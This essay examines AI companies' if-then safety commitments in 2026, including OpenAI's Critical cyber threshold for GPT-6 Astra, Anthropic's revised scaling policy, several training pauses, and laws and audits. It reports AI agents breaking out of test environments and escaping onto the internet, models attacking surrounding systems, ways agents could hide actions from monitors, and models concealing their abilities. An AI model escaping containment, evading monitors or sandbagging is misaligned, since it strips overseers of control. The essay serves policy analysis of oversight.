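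Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive. This is the main attraction of promising to halt if it does, since people who disagree about the odds can sign the same promise. Suppose a halt would cost a company $10 billion. An executive who sees a 5% chance of the capability appearing expects the promise to cost $0.5 billion. A colleague who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $6 billion, but also thinks the halt will be badly needed.

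The agreement may not last, though. The sceptical executive signed it partly because they believed they would never have to honour it, and they may look for a way out if they do.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Cybersecurity has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical. The framework is meant to address harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

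A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said this threshold sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the threshold, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had crossed it.

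OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

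No score automatically counts as Critical. The definition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number, and the expert tests that OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, but another company could have decided from the same results that its model was still below the threshold.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Its response in 2026 was more limited. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and said it now considered the safeguards sufficient. It released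 the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The company acted before it was sure of the rating, which is more cautious than the promise required. But some development continued throughout, and outsiders can't tell whether the controls in place in early August already met a Critical standard. OpenAI also decided when to confirm the rating, and by then it considered the safeguards ready.

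The same company controls enforcement. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Nobody outside OpenAI can use the framework to stop a release.

The safeguards have to work against both malicious users and the model itself. On tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against Astra, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that checks conversations and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber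 tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these defences could also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted this in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face break-in, and a model that recognised the test would also behave well.

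### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise to stop is in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own, but it promises to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review for some of the reports.

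The company still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise does not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

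Anthropic argues that pausing alone while competitors continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Suppose Anthropic's systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carry 3%, for a total of about 4%. If Anthropic stops, the rival's risk may rise as it takes over Anthropic's customers and researchers. A rise to 5% would make the total risk higher than before, while a rise to only 3.5% would make it lower. The argument therefore depends on how much a pause would increase the rival's risk, which nobody has measured.

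Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Changing the policy in advance was more honest than breaking it during a race would have been. But the change also shows that Anthropic kept the pledge only until doing so looked likely to require a sacrifice.

One of the people who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. Zvi, who is more critical, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

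Some earlier changes are easier to defend. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger protections. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally described, didn't justify them. Under the revised policy, reaching that level would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger protections, but would no longer automatically require them. Anthropic may have corrected a wrong first guess or removed an inconvenient trigger, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

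Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fourth revision in under five months. According to its changelog, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this freedom does not oblige it to pause.

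### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September both companies did pause some of their work:

| Pause | What triggered it | Written down beforehand? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | The break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra | Only the capability | Main pause lasted two weeks; largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Tests couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | Yes | Work resumed as it met the new controls |
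| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Claude models got into real computer systems during tests | No | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Partly | Training resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to isolate its research computers better and expand its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would require about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

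Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside testers' cybersecurity tests on unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The outside tests resumed after Anthropic asked testers to adopt new precautions, such as checking before each test that the model has no unintended internet access. Some of the riskiest training was still paused at the end of August.

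None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would have triggered this pause. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by widely trusted AI systems, and one concerns automated research. The company stopped because something had gone wrong, and it would presumably have stopped even without a policy.

OpenAI's September pause came closest to a working tripwire. Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, if its monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. The rule covered individual activities, but in September OpenAI went further and paused all training of its most capable models.

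That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed. It found no route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

Outsiders have only partly checked these repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

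In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the company's August pause a positive sign. She thinks companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than pause for a fixed period. By that measure, the length of a pause matters less than who decides that the standard has been met, and in all four cases the company itself decided.

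The pauses show that companies will stop for days or weeks, despite competition, when they have a specific fault to repair. They are much weaker evidence about what a company would do if it did not know how to make a model safe and a rival was about to overtake it.

### When the sign comes late or moves

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. That threshold is still useful because it was set for far greater harm, but the break-in shows that an if-then commitment based only on capability can fail to trigger before the first real incident. Anthropic had a similar problem with misalignment. After investigating its own incidents, it wrote that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test in which a model can't complete its task without breaking the rules.

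Models might also hide what they can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this. If a model performs worse in tests than in real use, the company must find a way to bring out its full abilities or assume a cautious upper limit for them, but this only works if somebody notices the difference.

If-then commitments let people postpone arguing about how likely a threat is, but even when a warning sign appears in time, they can still disagree about what it means. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also point to climate negotiations, in which uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies can prevent countries from acting together.

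Competition can change the threshold too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework just as its models reach the top thresholds, most of which date from 2023. A rewrite is reasonable after a break-in that the old version didn't account for, but it would be more reassuring if someone other than OpenAI had to approve the new one.

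Companies could address these weaknesses by listing incidents as well as capabilities among their triggers, and by acting when they can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did in August. They could also let an outside body judge the tests, though that body would probably need legal authority to overrule a company.

### Laws and audits

According to GovAI, company promises provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

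The EU has the strongest powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. Unlike an if-then commitment, the article doesn't specify a capability that automatically triggers these measures, so officials have to decide when the risk is serious enough.

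Illinois's SB 315, which lawmakers had passed by June 2026, requires auditors to check whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. This makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise, but the company can still weaken the promise openly. Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause and still passed such an audit, because its new framework no longer contained the pledge.

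A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would close this gap by having licensed auditors also judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The draft published in June didn't force companies to follow the auditors' advice, although an aide to one of its sponsors told Transformer that the final bill would. The bill would also prevent states from regulating AI model development for three years. Leading Democrats and some Republicans in the House were sceptical, so Transformer doubted it would pass.

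The US government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test advanced models before release. Dave Kasten, a commentator quoted by Transformer, thought the 30-day review was a reasonable compromise but asked how much the government would learn about models that companies were using internally. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew about it. Dean Ball, another commentator quoted by Transformer, called the order a mistake because it prepared the way for a licensing system.

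On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that breaks it could damage its reputation but would face no penalty under the accord.

### The forecast of a government restriction

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If 2028 passes without a restriction, these forecasts imply about a one in three chance of one by 2030 (25 of the remaining 75 percentage points).

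Panellists who expected an early restriction cited the Article 93 powers, which they expected to take effect in August 2026. They also thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can publish it.

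The question still appears to be open. The June US order on two Anthropic models didn't count, because both were already public. The limits on Astra's cyber capabilities don't count either, because OpenAI imposed them itself. The federal testing scheme and the White House accord are voluntary.

Restraint by companies could therefore make the forecast look wrong even if the danger remained. The forecast could also come true for a reason unrelated to malevolent AI, such as a government restricting a model because it gives bad medical advice.

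### Preparing without a date

Governments can also prepare for an AI crisis without choosing a threshold or predicting when the crisis will come. In capability-based planning, officials imagine many crises and ask what they would need to be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Somebody would have to detect the copying, a particular agency would have to take charge, and the government would need legal powers to have the computers shut down.

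The method defines each capability as an action paired with a target, such as containing a model already in use. Raters judge whether the capability would help, whether it would be ready in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

In the small trial described earlier, a government would have had to prepare 12 of the 13 rated capabilities in advance. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological attack or a cyberattack, but they were less ready for a loss of control over AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two first steps that need few resources: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and checking which AI companies and foreign regulators would cooperate. In the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built such cooperative networks only after the crisis had started.

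This approach also makes company promises more useful. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents achieves little if nobody in government can investigate a report and act on it. But a government still has to use either a forecast or a trigger to decide when to spend money on a capability it rarely needs.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center tried a narrower exercise in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The Belfer team imagined a terrorist attack with AI's help that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explains the results in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

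The team expects such an attack to involve either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight one. A company that controls access to its model can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, and watch for suspicious requests and users. Casper thinks these defences are strong when a company uses all of them. They mostly fail for open-weight models, because anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most. He says Hugging Face already hosts about 15,000 models with their safeguards removed.

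Casper is confident that an attack will eventually happen but doesn't give a date, so that prediction can't be scored. He also makes a prediction specific enough to score, which is that an open model will match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Open models tend to trail the best closed ones by about six months.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises can't prevent that, since they don't bind the developers of other models. If the six-month gap holds, an open model could reach Astra's level by about March 2027. A government could therefore use OpenAI's announcement of 1 September as its own trigger and give hospitals and power companies until then to fix the flaws such a model would find.
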